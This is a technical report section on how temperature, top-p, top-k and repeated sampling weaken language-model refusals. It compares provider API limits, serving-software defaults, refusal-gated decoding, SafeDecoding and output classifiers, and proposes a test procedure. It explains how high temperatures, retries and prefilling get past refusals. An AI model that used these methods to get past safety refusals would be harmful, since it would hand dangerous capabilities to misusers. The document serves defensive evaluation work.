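The third text, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is more closely tied to law. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as a voluntary framework under Article 56 of the AI Act. Following the code is one way for providers to show that they meet the Act's binding obligations. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they may use other appropriate methods instead, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement.

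The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, as the International Network notes in its own guidance. External validity means that test results hold under real conditions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a further requirement, that evaluators use methods good enough to bring out what a model can do. These methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects people to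 use it. The summary's examples include adapting the amount of computation, rate limits, tools and fine-tuning, but not temperature or top-p.

These general requirements arguably cover sampling settings anyway, because nobody can reproduce a test without knowing the temperature and the cutoffs. Someone who misuses an open-weight model can pick any settings and retry as often as they like, so a test of one response at one temperature doesn't reflect what that person can do. For a hosted model, whether such a test is adequate depends on which settings the provider lets users change. A provider could reply that the appendix covers evaluations of systemic risks, not general refusal benchmarks. That reply is weaker for requests about weapons or cyberattacks, where refusals are one of the safeguards that keep users from getting a dangerous capability.

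Some capability tests already use repeated attempts. The same Future of Life Institute comparison of eight developers includes pass@5 results from tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Applying the same calculation to refusals gives the any-of-five rate.

Refusal rates in developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, should be reported with the same details as benchmark scores. Two cards may give different rates because one developer took a single greedy response and the other took five at T = 1. Latif and colleagues found with Qwen3 that the reasoning mode matters too.

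### The settings side by side

The table lists the benchmarks alongside the two studies that sampled most systematically across temperatures. Xie and colleagues give only the temperature for MLCommons v0.5 and TrustLLM, so their other columns show a dash.

| Test | Temperature | Cutoffs | Responses per prompt | Reason for the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, main results | 0.7 for most models | none (top-p 1.0) | 1 | resembles ordinary use, common in earlier benchmarks |
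| SORRY-Bench, 26 models | 0.7 | none (top-p 1.0) | 3 | to measure random variation |
| SORRY-Bench, six models | 0 | no effect | 1 | to check the choice of 0.7 |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 0.01 | – | – | less variable responses |
| TrustLLM, free-text tasks | 1 | – | – | more diverse responses, closer to the worst case |
| Larsen | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | none | 5 at each temperature | to measure how stable refusals are |
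| Howard and colleagues | 1, 1.5, 2 | top-p 0.8 or 0.95 with top-k (p-less for Llama) | 10 at each temperature | to judge a method that protects refusals |

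## Limits on sampling settings in hosted and open-weight models

Benchmark designers fix the sampling settings to make scores comparable. A provider can also fix them for everyone who uses its hosted model, so that no one can use a setting it hasn't tested. Anthropic now does this on its newer Claude models, and OpenAI restricts the settings on many of its reasoning models. The developer of an open-weight model can only recommend settings.

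### Anthropic's changes from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's older models accept temperatures from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. They also accept top-p and top-k. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, AWS's *Request and Response* gives ranges of 0 to 1 for top-p and 0 to 500 for top-k.

The first relevant change came in May 2025, when Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use, according to its *Release Notes*. Users could set it back. The change would matter in the invented example, where the refusing opening has a probability of 0.99. That opening reaches the new cutoff alone, which excludes the answering opening that the old cutoff allowed. Few real refusals will have probabilities between the two values, and at less certain steps both cutoffs keep several tokens. Still, a provider that changes top-p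 for other reasons can also change how rare answers behave.

The same update let users set top-p between 0.95 and 1 with extended thinking, in which Claude writes out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic's documentation had only advised against changing both temperature and top-p, but in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting both in the same request. AWS lists the same restriction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

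Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, went much further by rejecting any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic says in its migration documentation that such requests return a 400 error, the standard code for an invalid request. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page also lists the three settings as no longer supported.

Anthropic's *Class* reference page for its Ruby library says that the API still accepts a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99 or more, for compatibility with older code, but rejects every value of top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page is slightly stricter. It says that top-p must be exactly 0.99 and can't be combined with temperature. Neither page explains whether an accepted value, such as a top-p of 1.0, changes the sampling or only avoids an error, so testers shouldn't assume that it has any effect.

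According to the Ruby page, the limits apply to models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Taken literally, that would include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out 12 days later. But Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* still describe requests to Sonnet 4.6 with non-default settings in November 2026, so the limits seem to begin with Opus 4.7.

These limits also apply to the newest models. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all reject non-default values, and such values can return an error in Claude Haiku 5.5, according to its October 2026 release notes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users of those two models, released on 9 November 2026, to leave out all three settings. The number of models that still allow changes is shrinking. Anthropic plans to retire one of them, Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November 2026.

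Anthropic's migration documentation gives no reason for the limits. It recommends guiding the model with prompts instead, and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI generated content*, non-default settings may also prevent text from several older models from reliably carrying a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as generated by Claude. Anthropic doesn't cite this or safety as the reason for the limits.

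The change did not affect access to high temperatures, because the older range already ended at 1, which is now the only temperature allowed. Users lost access to lower temperatures and tighter cutoffs, the settings closest to greedy decoding.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's limits on sampling settings depend on whether the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes the reasoning effort setting, which controls how many tokens the model spends on reasoning. The default for GPT-5.2 is "none". A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api* quotes OpenAI's guidance that GPT-5.2 supports temperature, top-p and the option to return token probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none".

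A tester can vary GPT-5.2's temperature only with reasoning off, and the results may not hold with reasoning on. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on changed refusals in Qwen3 even under greedy decoding.

The rules also vary within the GPT-5 series. According to a user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, if a request omits the reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 doesn't, because their default reasoning settings differ. Forum posts are weaker evidence than OpenAI's documentation, but they agree that its reasoning models mostly reject sampling settings. Such limits date back to at least 2024, when the SORRY-Bench researchers had to run o1-preview and o1-mini at T = 1.

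Sometimes a sampling setting comes from somewhere other than the request. In *Top_p problem when running gpt-5.2 API*, a user reported an error about an unsupported top-p value they had never set. Another participant found that the error occurred with a stored prompt but not with instructions sent directly. A tester who reads only the test script could easily miss such a setting.

Google was more permissive with Gemini 3 in late 2025. Its API accepted temperatures from 0 to 2, although Google advised developers to keep the default of 1. High-temperature tests such as those by Howard and colleagues would matter more for an API with that range than for Anthropic's.

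| Model and service | Settings a user can change | Response to other values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's API | temperature or top-p, not both | not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Anthropic's API | none, apart from compatible values | error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, OpenRouter | none | ignored |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, OpenAI's API | temperature and top-p | – |
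| GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, OpenAI's API | neither temperature nor top-p | error |
| Gemini 3 in late 2025, Google's API | temperature from 0 to 2, top-p | – |

### When a service ignores the setting

OpenRouter passes users' requests to models from many developers through a single API. According to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, it silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, and the requests still succeed. This keeps old applications working, but it is much worse than an error for someone testing refusals, who may not realise that the settings had no effect.

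Suppose a researcher sends each prompt to Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter five times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1. All 15 responses to each prompt come from the default settings, so the test runs one condition three times. The refusal rates will be about the same in each group, and the researcher will conclude that the model's refusals don't depend on temperature. If the rates differ by chance, the researcher may instead report a temperature effect that doesn't exist.

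The supposed greedy results would be the most misleading. If every prompt matched the invented example, the model would refuse all of them every time under true greedy decoding. If the setting were ignored, about 4.4% of prompts would get at least one response that opens with an answer in five draws. The researcher might blame batching or rounding errors for variation that comes from sampling at T = 1.

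An API can also accept a value and convert it to a different one. In March 2025, DeepSeek introduced a conversion for its V3 model under which a requested temperature of 1 ran at 0.3, and a requested 2 ran at 1.3. A test at temperature 1 through DeepSeek's API would therefore use very different sampling from a test at temperature 1 on the downloaded weights.

A harmless prompt is enough to check whether a service applies the temperature setting. Suppose a model, asked to pick one of two colours, picks blue 80% of the time at T = 1. If a single token decides the answer, it should pick blue about 94% of the time at T = 0.5. That difference is easy to see with 200 samples at each setting. If the model picks blue about 80% of the time at both settings, the service has probably ignored the temperature change.

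Repeating the check at the start of each test is worthwhile because services change how they validate requests. One cloud service used to accept a top-p of 0, which makes no sense because the nucleus would contain no probability, but later began to reject it. Only the validation changed, but a script that had sent this value for months would then fail, which would at least alert the tester to the change.

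### What fixed settings prevent

A provider that fixes the sampling settings needs to test refusals at only one combination of temperature and cutoffs. Users can't find a failure at T = 1.7 that the provider missed, because they can't choose that temperature. This is an advantage because testing many combinations takes a lot of samples, and it's hard to know which ones will make refusals fail.

Fixing the sampling settings does not stop users from repeating a request at the default. In Howard and colleagues' tests, fixing the models at T = 1 would only reduce the any-of-10 rate to about half its value at T = 2. The provider would still need to limit retries or use another safeguard, such as a classifier that checks requests or responses.

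Limiting retries is harder when many people share one account, as may happen when a service resells access. In October 2026, Anthropic added user profiles, which let these services identify the end customer for each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one customer instead of the whole organisation. A provider could also use this information to notice one person repeating a refused request, although the release notes don't describe that use.

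The default that a provider fixes also matters, because Larsen's models flipped less often at T = 0.3 than at T = 1. A company that wants steadier behaviour in its own product can lower the temperature if the API allows it. The newer Claude models don't allow this, so the company has to rely on prompts, whose effects on the model's probabilities are harder to predict.

### What fixed settings cost

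When providers limit sampling settings, users lose a simple control over how varied the output is. Someone generating test data or story ideas may want more variety than the default gives, and someone extracting dates from invoices usually wants less. Asking for more or less variety in the prompt can work, but the effect depends on the model and the wording, whereas temperature has a known effect on every next-token probability.

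Greedy decoding on a hosted model was never fully reproducible, so losing it hurts reproducibility less than one might expect, but it did help. In Larsen's greedy tests, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself exactly for most prompts, which would be very unlikely for long responses at T = 1. The Ruby library's list of request settings has no seed either, so a researcher can't request the same random draw again from the newer Claude models. The best available substitute is to keep every response and report how much the results varied.

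Fixed sampling settings also affect studies of other companies' models, because many researchers use hosted models as judges. Greedy decoding would have made Larsen's judge more consistent, but researchers who use a newer Claude model as the judge can't turn it on. They can instead label each response several times and take the majority label, which costs several times as much.

Limits on sampling settings hinder outside researchers most when they look for rare failures. In the invented example, a researcher would need about 330 samples at T = 1 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one response that opens by answering, but only 33 at T = 2 with top-k 20. A researcher who can raise the temperature can therefore use fewer samples to find prompts with weak refusals at T = 2, then sample only those prompts heavily at the default.

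The Ruby library has no option to return token probabilities, which would let a researcher estimate the chance of an answer without drawing hundreds of samples. Anthropic has also stopped accepting prefilled responses on its newer models, so outsiders can't use them to repeat the experiment by Qi and colleagues in which the response begins with a few tokens of a harmful answer. Removing prefilling has the clear benefit of blocking a known way around refusals, but it also means that only Anthropic can measure how well these models recover after starting a harmful answer.

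### Capped ranges, banned combinations and approved users

A capped range keeps some of the variety and removes the most extreme settings. How much it protects refusals depends on where the cap is set. The table applies different caps to the invented example, again assuming that top-k is 20 and that the first token decides the whole response.

| Highest temperature allowed | Answering opening in one draw | At least one in ten draws |
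|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 1.2 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 4.2% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 8.7% | 60% |

The chance that a response begins by answering instead of refusing rises steadily with temperature, with no safe threshold. At a cap of 1.2, that chance is roughly double what it is at T = 1. A provider could choose a cap by deciding how many non-refusals it can tolerate in a given number of tries, then testing at that cap. It would also need to test lower temperatures, because the model may refuse prompts it usually answers even less often there.

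Protecting refusals would require a maximum top-p, because lower values remove more of the unlikely openings. Anthropic's 2025 rule for extended thinking instead set a minimum of 0.95, so users could loosen the cutoff but couldn't tighten it very far. A maximum of 0.9 would protect firm refusals, at least at T = 1, but it would do little for weaker ones, and writers would lose some of the less common words that add variety.

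Capping sampling settings harms reproducibility and outside research less than fixing them does, provided the allowed range includes greedy decoding. Researchers can still measure a trend within that range, but they can't safely extend the trend past the cap. In Howard and colleagues' tests, for example, Llama 3.1 held up fairly well to T = 1.5 and then got much worse by T = 2.

Banning combined changes to temperature and top-p mainly reduces the number of settings a provider must test. With five values of each, allowing any pair means testing 25 combinations. If users can change only one setting from its default, there are nine, counting the shared default once. The ban also prevents interactions that are hard to predict, such as a high temperature making unlikely openings more probable while a tight top-p cutoff keeps the text readable.

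A provider that restricts sampling settings should consider which combinations remain available. If users can set T = 2 only when there is no cutoff, most of the output will be gibberish, which prevents most readable non-refusals but also makes the setting useless. If users can still set top-k, banning the combination of temperature and top-p may not remove the readable non-refusals. The ban has little effect on variety and reproducibility, since most users need only one of the settings, but it is more of a nuisance for researchers. For example, Joshi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.9, and nobody could repeat that exact setup on Claude Opus 4.1.

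Giving approved users a wider range of sampling settings would avoid much of the damage to research. Ordinary users would get the default or a narrow range, and researchers could apply for the rest. Providers already need most of the systems this would require. Anthropic, for instance, limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified, but it applies the same sampling limits to that model as to Fable 5.2, so verified organisations get no extra control over temperature.

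Researchers can also apply to Anthropic for continued access to some retired models, including Claude Opus 3, whose sampling settings are still adjustable. This access helps with historical comparisons but can't show how current models would behave at other settings.

Applying for approval takes time, and the company decides who gets to look for problems in its product. Other researchers can't check the results unless they get access too. Approved accounts can also leak or be misused, although refusals would only fail more often per attempt for someone with such an account, who wouldn't gain a new kind of access. Still, this seems like the best of these measures for a provider that wants to restrict public settings, so long as approval doesn't depend on what the researcher expects to find. A much simpler version would allow the wider range only in a separate research API with strict volume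 limits.

### Shipped settings in open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't impose any of these limits on someone who runs the model on their own hardware. Instead, it usually publishes recommended sampling settings with the weights, often in a file called `generation_config.json`. Llama 3.1's chat models, for example, come with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Qwen2.5-7B's chat version comes with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8, a top-k of 20 and a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

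Whether these settings apply depends on the serving software. In their 2025 versions, both Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM, a widely used serving program, read the file by default and use its values for any setting the request leaves out. A request to Qwen2.5 on such a server that sets only T = 2 therefore also runs with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20.

An administrator can start vLLM with an option that makes it ignore the file, and the same request then runs at T = 2 with no cutoff. In the invented example, the server that uses the file would always choose the refusing opening, while the one that ignores it would produce nonsense about 90% of the time, even though both testers would truthfully report testing the same model at temperature 2.

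Leaving a setting out of a request is therefore different from turning it off. To test without a cutoff, a researcher has to explicitly set top-p to 1 and disable top-k in whatever way the software requires. It also helps to record the settings the server used, because the request doesn't contain all of them.

### The order of temperature and truncation in serving software

Transformers and vLLM both apply temperature before top-k and top-p, which is why Llama 3.1 produces degenerate output at T = 2 and the top-p it ships with.

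llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, does the reverse by default. It applies top-k and top-p first and temperature last. Its 2025 versions also used their own default cutoffs, including top-k 40 and top-p 0.95, and let users rearrange the steps. With these defaults, the invented example would open with a refusal at any temperature.

A user could therefore send the same prompt, temperature and top-p to the same model in vLLM and llama.cpp and get mostly gibberish from one and a firm refusal from the other. Anyone comparing refusal rates from two studies needs to know which program each study used and whether the researchers changed its default order for applying temperature and top-p. The name of the hosting company also helps, since the company may run either program or its own software.

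A hosting company can protect firm refusals, though not weaker ones, by applying a top-p cutoff before temperature and not letting users loosen the cutoff. No temperature can then bring back an answer that the cutoff has removed. Users can still raise the temperature to get more variety at steps where several tokens survive, so this reduces variety less than fixing the temperature would.

A company hosting an open-weight model can fix or cap its sampling settings, as Anthropic does for Claude, but this protects only that company's service. A user who wants a different temperature can go to another host or download the model, and the developer has no technical means of stopping them.

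## Making the refusal decision before sampling begins

A provider that hosts a model can limit the sampling settings, or it can determine whether the model refuses before sampling begins and then allow any temperature. Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which takes the second approach. It checks the model's greedy response, because temperature doesn't affect it, and lets the model sample only if that response doesn't start like a refusal.

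### How the gate works

The method needs a list of openings a particular model uses when it refuses. When a prompt arrives, the model starts a greedy response, and the software compares the text with the list after each token. Greedy decoding continues as long as the text starts with one of the openings or could still become one, and if the response finishes this way, the user gets it. Once the text can no longer match any opening, the software discards it and samples a new response from the original prompt, at the temperature and cutoffs the user requested.

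Suppose a user asks Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2 how to break into a neighbour's email. The greedy response starts with "I'm sorry, but I", as do 87 of the model's 91 greedy refusals on JailbreakBench's harmful prompts. Every token matches the list, so the model finishes the refusal greedily. A new seed gives the same refusal, apart from occasional rounding differences. In the invented example from the first section, the any-of-10 rate at T = 2 with top-k 20 would fall from about 60% to zero.

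Now suppose the user asks which instrument to learn first, and the greedy response starts with "I think". The "I" could lead to "I cannot", so greedy decoding continues for one more token. No opening on the list starts with "I think", so the software discards both tokens and samples from the beginning at T = 2. The new response might open with "I think", "The piano" or anything else the sampler would normally produce.

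The software discards "I think" and samples the whole response, because otherwise every response to this prompt would start with those two words. The decision to sample doesn't depend on any sampled text, so each possible response to a released prompt has exactly the probability it would have without the gate. A method that sampled first and then rejected some of the results would change those probabilities.

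Starting again takes little extra compute because the model stores intermediate results for every prompt token (the KV cache) and reuses them for the sampled response. For prompts the model answers, the extra work is an average of 1.4 to 3.1 greedy tokens plus the restart. When the gate refuses a prompt, no generated text is discarded. Median latency on non-refusals rose by 2.2% to 4.3%, depending on the model. Those responses had at most 128 tokens, and the delay comes at the start, so it should be a smaller share of the total time for longer responses.

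The researchers built the lists by starting with general refusal phrases and adding openings for each model. Each model responded to 1,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, once with greedy decoding and ten times at T = 1. A judge model labelled the responses, and a new opening joined the list only if at least 98% of the responses starting with it were refusals. This added 2 openings for Qwen2.5 and 20 for Gemma-4-E2B, with the other models in between.

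### Results at temperature 2

Across the models and datasets, the gate raised the average share of greedy refusals preserved at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. Its effect was larger when users retry. It lowered the any-of-10 rate from a range of 14.50% to 38.17% across the models to a range of 1.52% to 11.92%.

| Model | Any-of-10 rate, ordinary sampling | Any-of-10 rate, gated | Greedy refusals the gate missed | Samples on missed prompts that were non-refusals |
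|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.11% | 11.92% | 20.33% | 20.58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.55% | 5.23% | 7.40% | 28.30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.39% | 6.27% | 9.77% | 28.50% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 20.34% | 4.65% | 7.62% | 22.70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38.17% | 5.88% | 8.17% | 36.82% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14.50% | 1.52% | 2.69% | 29.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.59% | 1.98% | 2.52% | 40.36% |

Every gated rate in the table is lower than the same model's rate with ordinary sampling at T = 1, so in these tests the gate protected refusals at T = 2 better than capping the temperature at 1 would have. The gate also helped at T = 1, where the any-of-10 rates fell from a range of 3.15–17.16% to 1.25–9.58%.

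The gate misses a greedy refusal when the refusal's opening isn't on the list. The model then samples a response, which may still be a refusal. The gate missed a fifth of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, the highest share for any model, but only a fifth of the samples on those prompts were non-refusals. The gate rarely missed Llama's refusals, but when it did, the samples were non-refusals about twice as often. Across all seven models, 37% of the missed refusals opened by deflecting, for example with a statement of the assistant's purpose. Another 26% opened by objecting to the request, and 25% refused outright in unlisted words, such as "No, I cannot".

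Retrying still works on the prompts the gate misses, because the gate nearly always misses them again. For Qwen2.5, more than half of the missed prompts produced at least one non-refusal in ten samples.

Loosening the gate does not solve this. Howard and colleagues tested a looser version on Llama that stays with a refusal even when the greedy token is not on the list, as long as listed alternatives hold at least 5% of the probability. On WildJailbreak, it raised the share of refusals preserved at T = 2 from 98.5% to 99.3%. On JailbreakBench, the standard gate already preserved every refusal, and the looser one lowered agreement with the dataset's labels from 89.35% to 84.00%. The model must have refused more harmless prompts, since refusing more harmful ones would have raised agreement.

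### Reading the decision from the model's activations

A second version of the gate skips many of the greedy attempts by predicting refusal from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. A classifier with at most 5,121 parameters estimates the probability of refusal from one layer's activations. If the probability is above a high threshold, the model returns its greedy response, even if the opening isn't on the list. If it is below a low threshold, the model starts sampling immediately. For probabilities between the two thresholds, the system uses the text gate.

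The researchers set the low threshold so that at most 0.5% of refusals in a calibration set would skip the gate. Depending on the model, 205 to 275 of the 500 calibration prompts went straight to sampling, with at most one refusal lost per model. The high threshold had to be at least 98% precise on prompts the text gate would release. No threshold met this requirement for Llama, whose text gate had missed only eight refusals, so Llama used only the low threshold.

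This version raised median latency by at most 0.5%. For six of the models, that figure excludes reading the activations, which the researchers had computed in advance. They built the complete system only for Llama, where it raised latency by 0.2%, so the small increase is plausible but supported by only one full measurement. The any-of-10 rate at T = 2 was lower than with the text gate for four models and higher for three.

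### Comparison with classifiers and SafeDecoding

The most obvious alternative is to write a full greedy response first, check it against the same list, and sample only if it isn't a refusal. Howard and colleagues tested this along with three classifiers that screen the prompt. If a classifier flags the prompt, the model uses greedy decoding; otherwise, it samples as usual.

LlamaGuard-4, a separate model made by Meta, labels prompts as safe or unsafe. *Shieldstral* (2026) introduced a classifier with 3 billion parameters that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. Its score comes directly from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it involves no random draw. The third classifier, TPC, comes from *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) and reads the target model's own activations. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, and TPC adds terms that multiply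 activations.

SafeDecoding instead changes the probabilities of the first tokens for every prompt. Howard and colleagues could test it only on Llama because the other models had no compatible version.

| Method | Greedy refusals preserved at T = 2 (mean) | Greedily answered prompts left on ordinary sampling (range) | Added median latency on those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 91.9% | 100% | none |
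| Full greedy response first | 98.3% | 98–100% | 93–99% |
| Refusal gate | 98.3% | 98–100% | 2.2–4.3% |
| Activation variant | 98.1% | 98–100% | 0–0.5% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 95.3% | 86–97% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 97.5% | 47–93% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 97.3% | 23–99% | 0.6–1.8% |
| SafeDecoding (Llama only) | 98.8% | not defined | 4.0% |

Generating the full greedy response preserved no more refusals than the gate did, so stopping early loses almost no refusals. Shieldstral and TPC were mostly faster than the text gate, but they moved many more prompts to greedy decoding. A harmless prompt that they move still gets its usual greedy answer, but the user loses the variety that a high temperature would have added.

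The comparison favours the gate because both preservation measures treat the model's greedy choice as correct. The gate copies that choice, while the classifiers estimate whether a prompt is harmful. If a classifier flags a harmful prompt that the model answers under greedy decoding, the flag is correct about the prompt but counts as an error. The flag also can't block the answer, because it only sends the prompt to greedy decoding, where the model answers it.

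On WildJailbreak, this could explain nearly all of the apparent errors with Qwen2.5. About 21% of the 1,184 prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding are labelled harmful. Shieldstral moved 18% of the 1,184 to greedy decoding, and TPC moved 21%. On JailbreakBench, though, the classifiers flagged many harmless prompts. Of the 96 prompts that Qwen2.5 answered under greedy decoding, 9 were harmful, but Shieldstral flagged 49 and TPC flagged 72. JailbreakBench is a hard test because it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a related subject.

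Scoring the final responses against the datasets' labels is fairer to the classifiers. By that measure, the gate refused more of the harmful prompts than Shieldstral did in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but it answered fewer of the harmless ones in at least 20.

SafeDecoding can do something the gate can't, which is to turn a greedy answer into a refusal. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the expert, to refuse harmful requests. For the first two tokens of each response, they combined the probabilities p from the original model with those from the expert:

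`score = p + 3 × (p_expert − p)`

Suppose a refusing token has a probability of 10% in the original model and 25% in the expert, while an answering token has 60% and 45%. The refusing token then scores 0.55 and the answering token 0.15. If these are the only two candidates, rescaling gives the refusing token a 79% chance, although the answering token was six times as likely in the original model. In the original tests, greedy decoding then generated the rest of the response. Xu and colleagues also tried top-p sampling and found that protection weakened slightly as p rose, because the sampler could still pick the suppressed tokens.

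In the tests on Llama 3.1 at T = 2, SafeDecoding refused 93.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 75.7% for the gate. But it answered only 33.9% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, compared with 86.4% for the gate. Few providers would accept that loss. Part of it may be because SafeDecoding's expert model was a version of Llama 3 rather than 3.1. Xu and colleagues had found much smaller losses on older models, where scores on a general helpfulness test fell by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2.

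*Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, describes a blunter method. When a detector flags a prompt, the software inserts the start of a refusal before decoding begins. Temperature cannot change those words because the sampler never draws them, but the method refuses harmless prompts when the detector wrongly flags them.

### Where the gate doesn't help

If a model answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding, the gate releases the prompt and the model samples as usual. The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts under greedy decoding, 76.6% with ordinary sampling at T = 2, and 68.5% with the gate. The gated figure is the lowest because the gate keeps every refusal from greedy decoding, and sampling can add refusals on the released prompts. These added refusals are useful on the dataset's harmful prompts,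 where the model refused 95.0% under greedy decoding, 94.1% with ordinary sampling, and 96.8% with the gate.

The list of openings is specific to each model, so a provider would have to rebuild it for every new version. A different system prompt or language could also change how a model words its refusals. Harmless text can match the list too. If a user asks for a story and its greedy version starts with "I'm sorry, but I", the whole story is decoded greedily, whatever temperature the user chose. Such cases were rare in the tests, where the gate still used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding.

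Howard and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought first, so a gate that checks the opening of the answer would have to run after that, and discarding the attempt could then waste far more than three tokens.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the gate out, so it can protect only a hosted service or a product whose users don't control the software. The study first appeared in July 2026, and nobody seems to have reported deploying the gate or published an independent test of it. The researchers have promised to release their code. The Llama results depend on a truncation rule from *p-less Sampling* by Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), two of whom worked on the gate. A test by another group, on a current reasoning model with its shipped settings, would be more informative than further runs of the same design.

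### Checking the response instead

An output classifier uses only the prompt and the text written so far, so it classifies the same text the same way whether the model wrote it at T = 0.5 or T = 2. It can therefore also catch the answers that the gate lets through, which the model would give even under greedy decoding.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small classifier of this kind, built on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It classifies the response as safe or unsafe at every token in a single pass, so a service can stop a response partway through. Its policy counts a response as unsafe if it refuses first and then complies, which a check of the opening alone would miss.

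Temperature still affects how often the classifier has to catch something. For one response,

`P(harmful text gets through) = P(model writes it) × P(classifier misses it)`

In the invented example, suppose every response that opens with an answer is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of them. At T = 1, 0.9% of responses are harmful and 0.045% get through. At T = 2 with top-k 20, the figures are 8.7% and about 0.44%. Failures are still about ten times as common at the higher temperature, but the classifier makes them 20 times rarer at either setting. Over ten independent draws at T = 2, it cuts the chance that at least one harmful answer gets through from 60% to about 4%.

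The 5% miss rate could change with temperature if unusual wording makes harmful text harder to recognise. The misses may also cluster on certain prompts, and the average would then understate how much harmful text a user can get by retrying those prompts. An output classifier depends less on the sampling settings than a refusal does, but providers should still test it on responses generated at the highest temperature they allow.

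*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed to check every response. A simple probe on the model's activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a second stage that includes a larger classifier. This uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier on everything. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% refusal rate of an earlier version.

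In over 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, nobody found a single attack that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The tests covered jailbreaks, not sampling settings, and the questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier trained for such a narrow area leaves most other requests to the model's own refusals. A provider could therefore use the gate to keep the model's ordinary refusals stable at high temperatures, and the classifier to catch the most dangerous answers, whatever led the model to write them.

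## How a provider can test refusals across sampling settings

A provider needs to know how often refusals fail at each setting people can use, whether it caps those settings, adds a refusal gate or lets users choose freely. No published document seems to give a complete procedure for measuring this. The closest is the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which doesn't cover refusal testing, though much of its advice on sampling, judging and record-keeping still applies. The procedure below combines that advice with methods from the refusal studies and recent work on evaluation statistics. Steps that these sources don't cover are new proposals.

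| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. List the settings users can reach and confirm that they work | The network recommends recording settings and serving details; the check is a proposal |
| 2. Choose a grid of settings | proposal |
| 3. Collect harmful, borderline and benign prompts | Howard and colleagues used harmful and benign prompts; the separate borderline group is a proposal |
| 4. Sample each prompt repeatedly | the network and Larsen recommend it |
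| 5. Label each kind of response separately and check the judge against people | labels adapted from Howard and colleagues and Larsen; the network recommends the human check |
| 6. Report four rates for each setting | proposal, using published measures |
| 7. Set thresholds in advance and retest after changes | the network describes preregistration as best practice; the thresholds and retests are proposals |

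### Listing the settings and choosing a grid

The list of settings to test should cover every temperature, top-p and top-k that users can reach, including through companies that resell the model. A reseller may have different defaults or silently ignore a setting, so the provider should quickly check each reseller with a harmless prompt. The provider should also record the reasoning mode, the serving software, the number format and whether safety filters are on. The test measures the model's own refusals when the filters are off and what users can get when they are on.

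Testing every combination is impossible, but a grid can cover the extremes. *Q-resafe* (2025), a study of quantized models, used 49 combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k for each request. A first screen can manage with fewer. Suppose an API accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 and any top-p, defaults to T = 1 with top-p 0.95, and applies temperature first. These 12 settings would be a reasonable start:

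| Temperature | Top-p values |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | no effect |
| 0.5 | 0.95, 1 |
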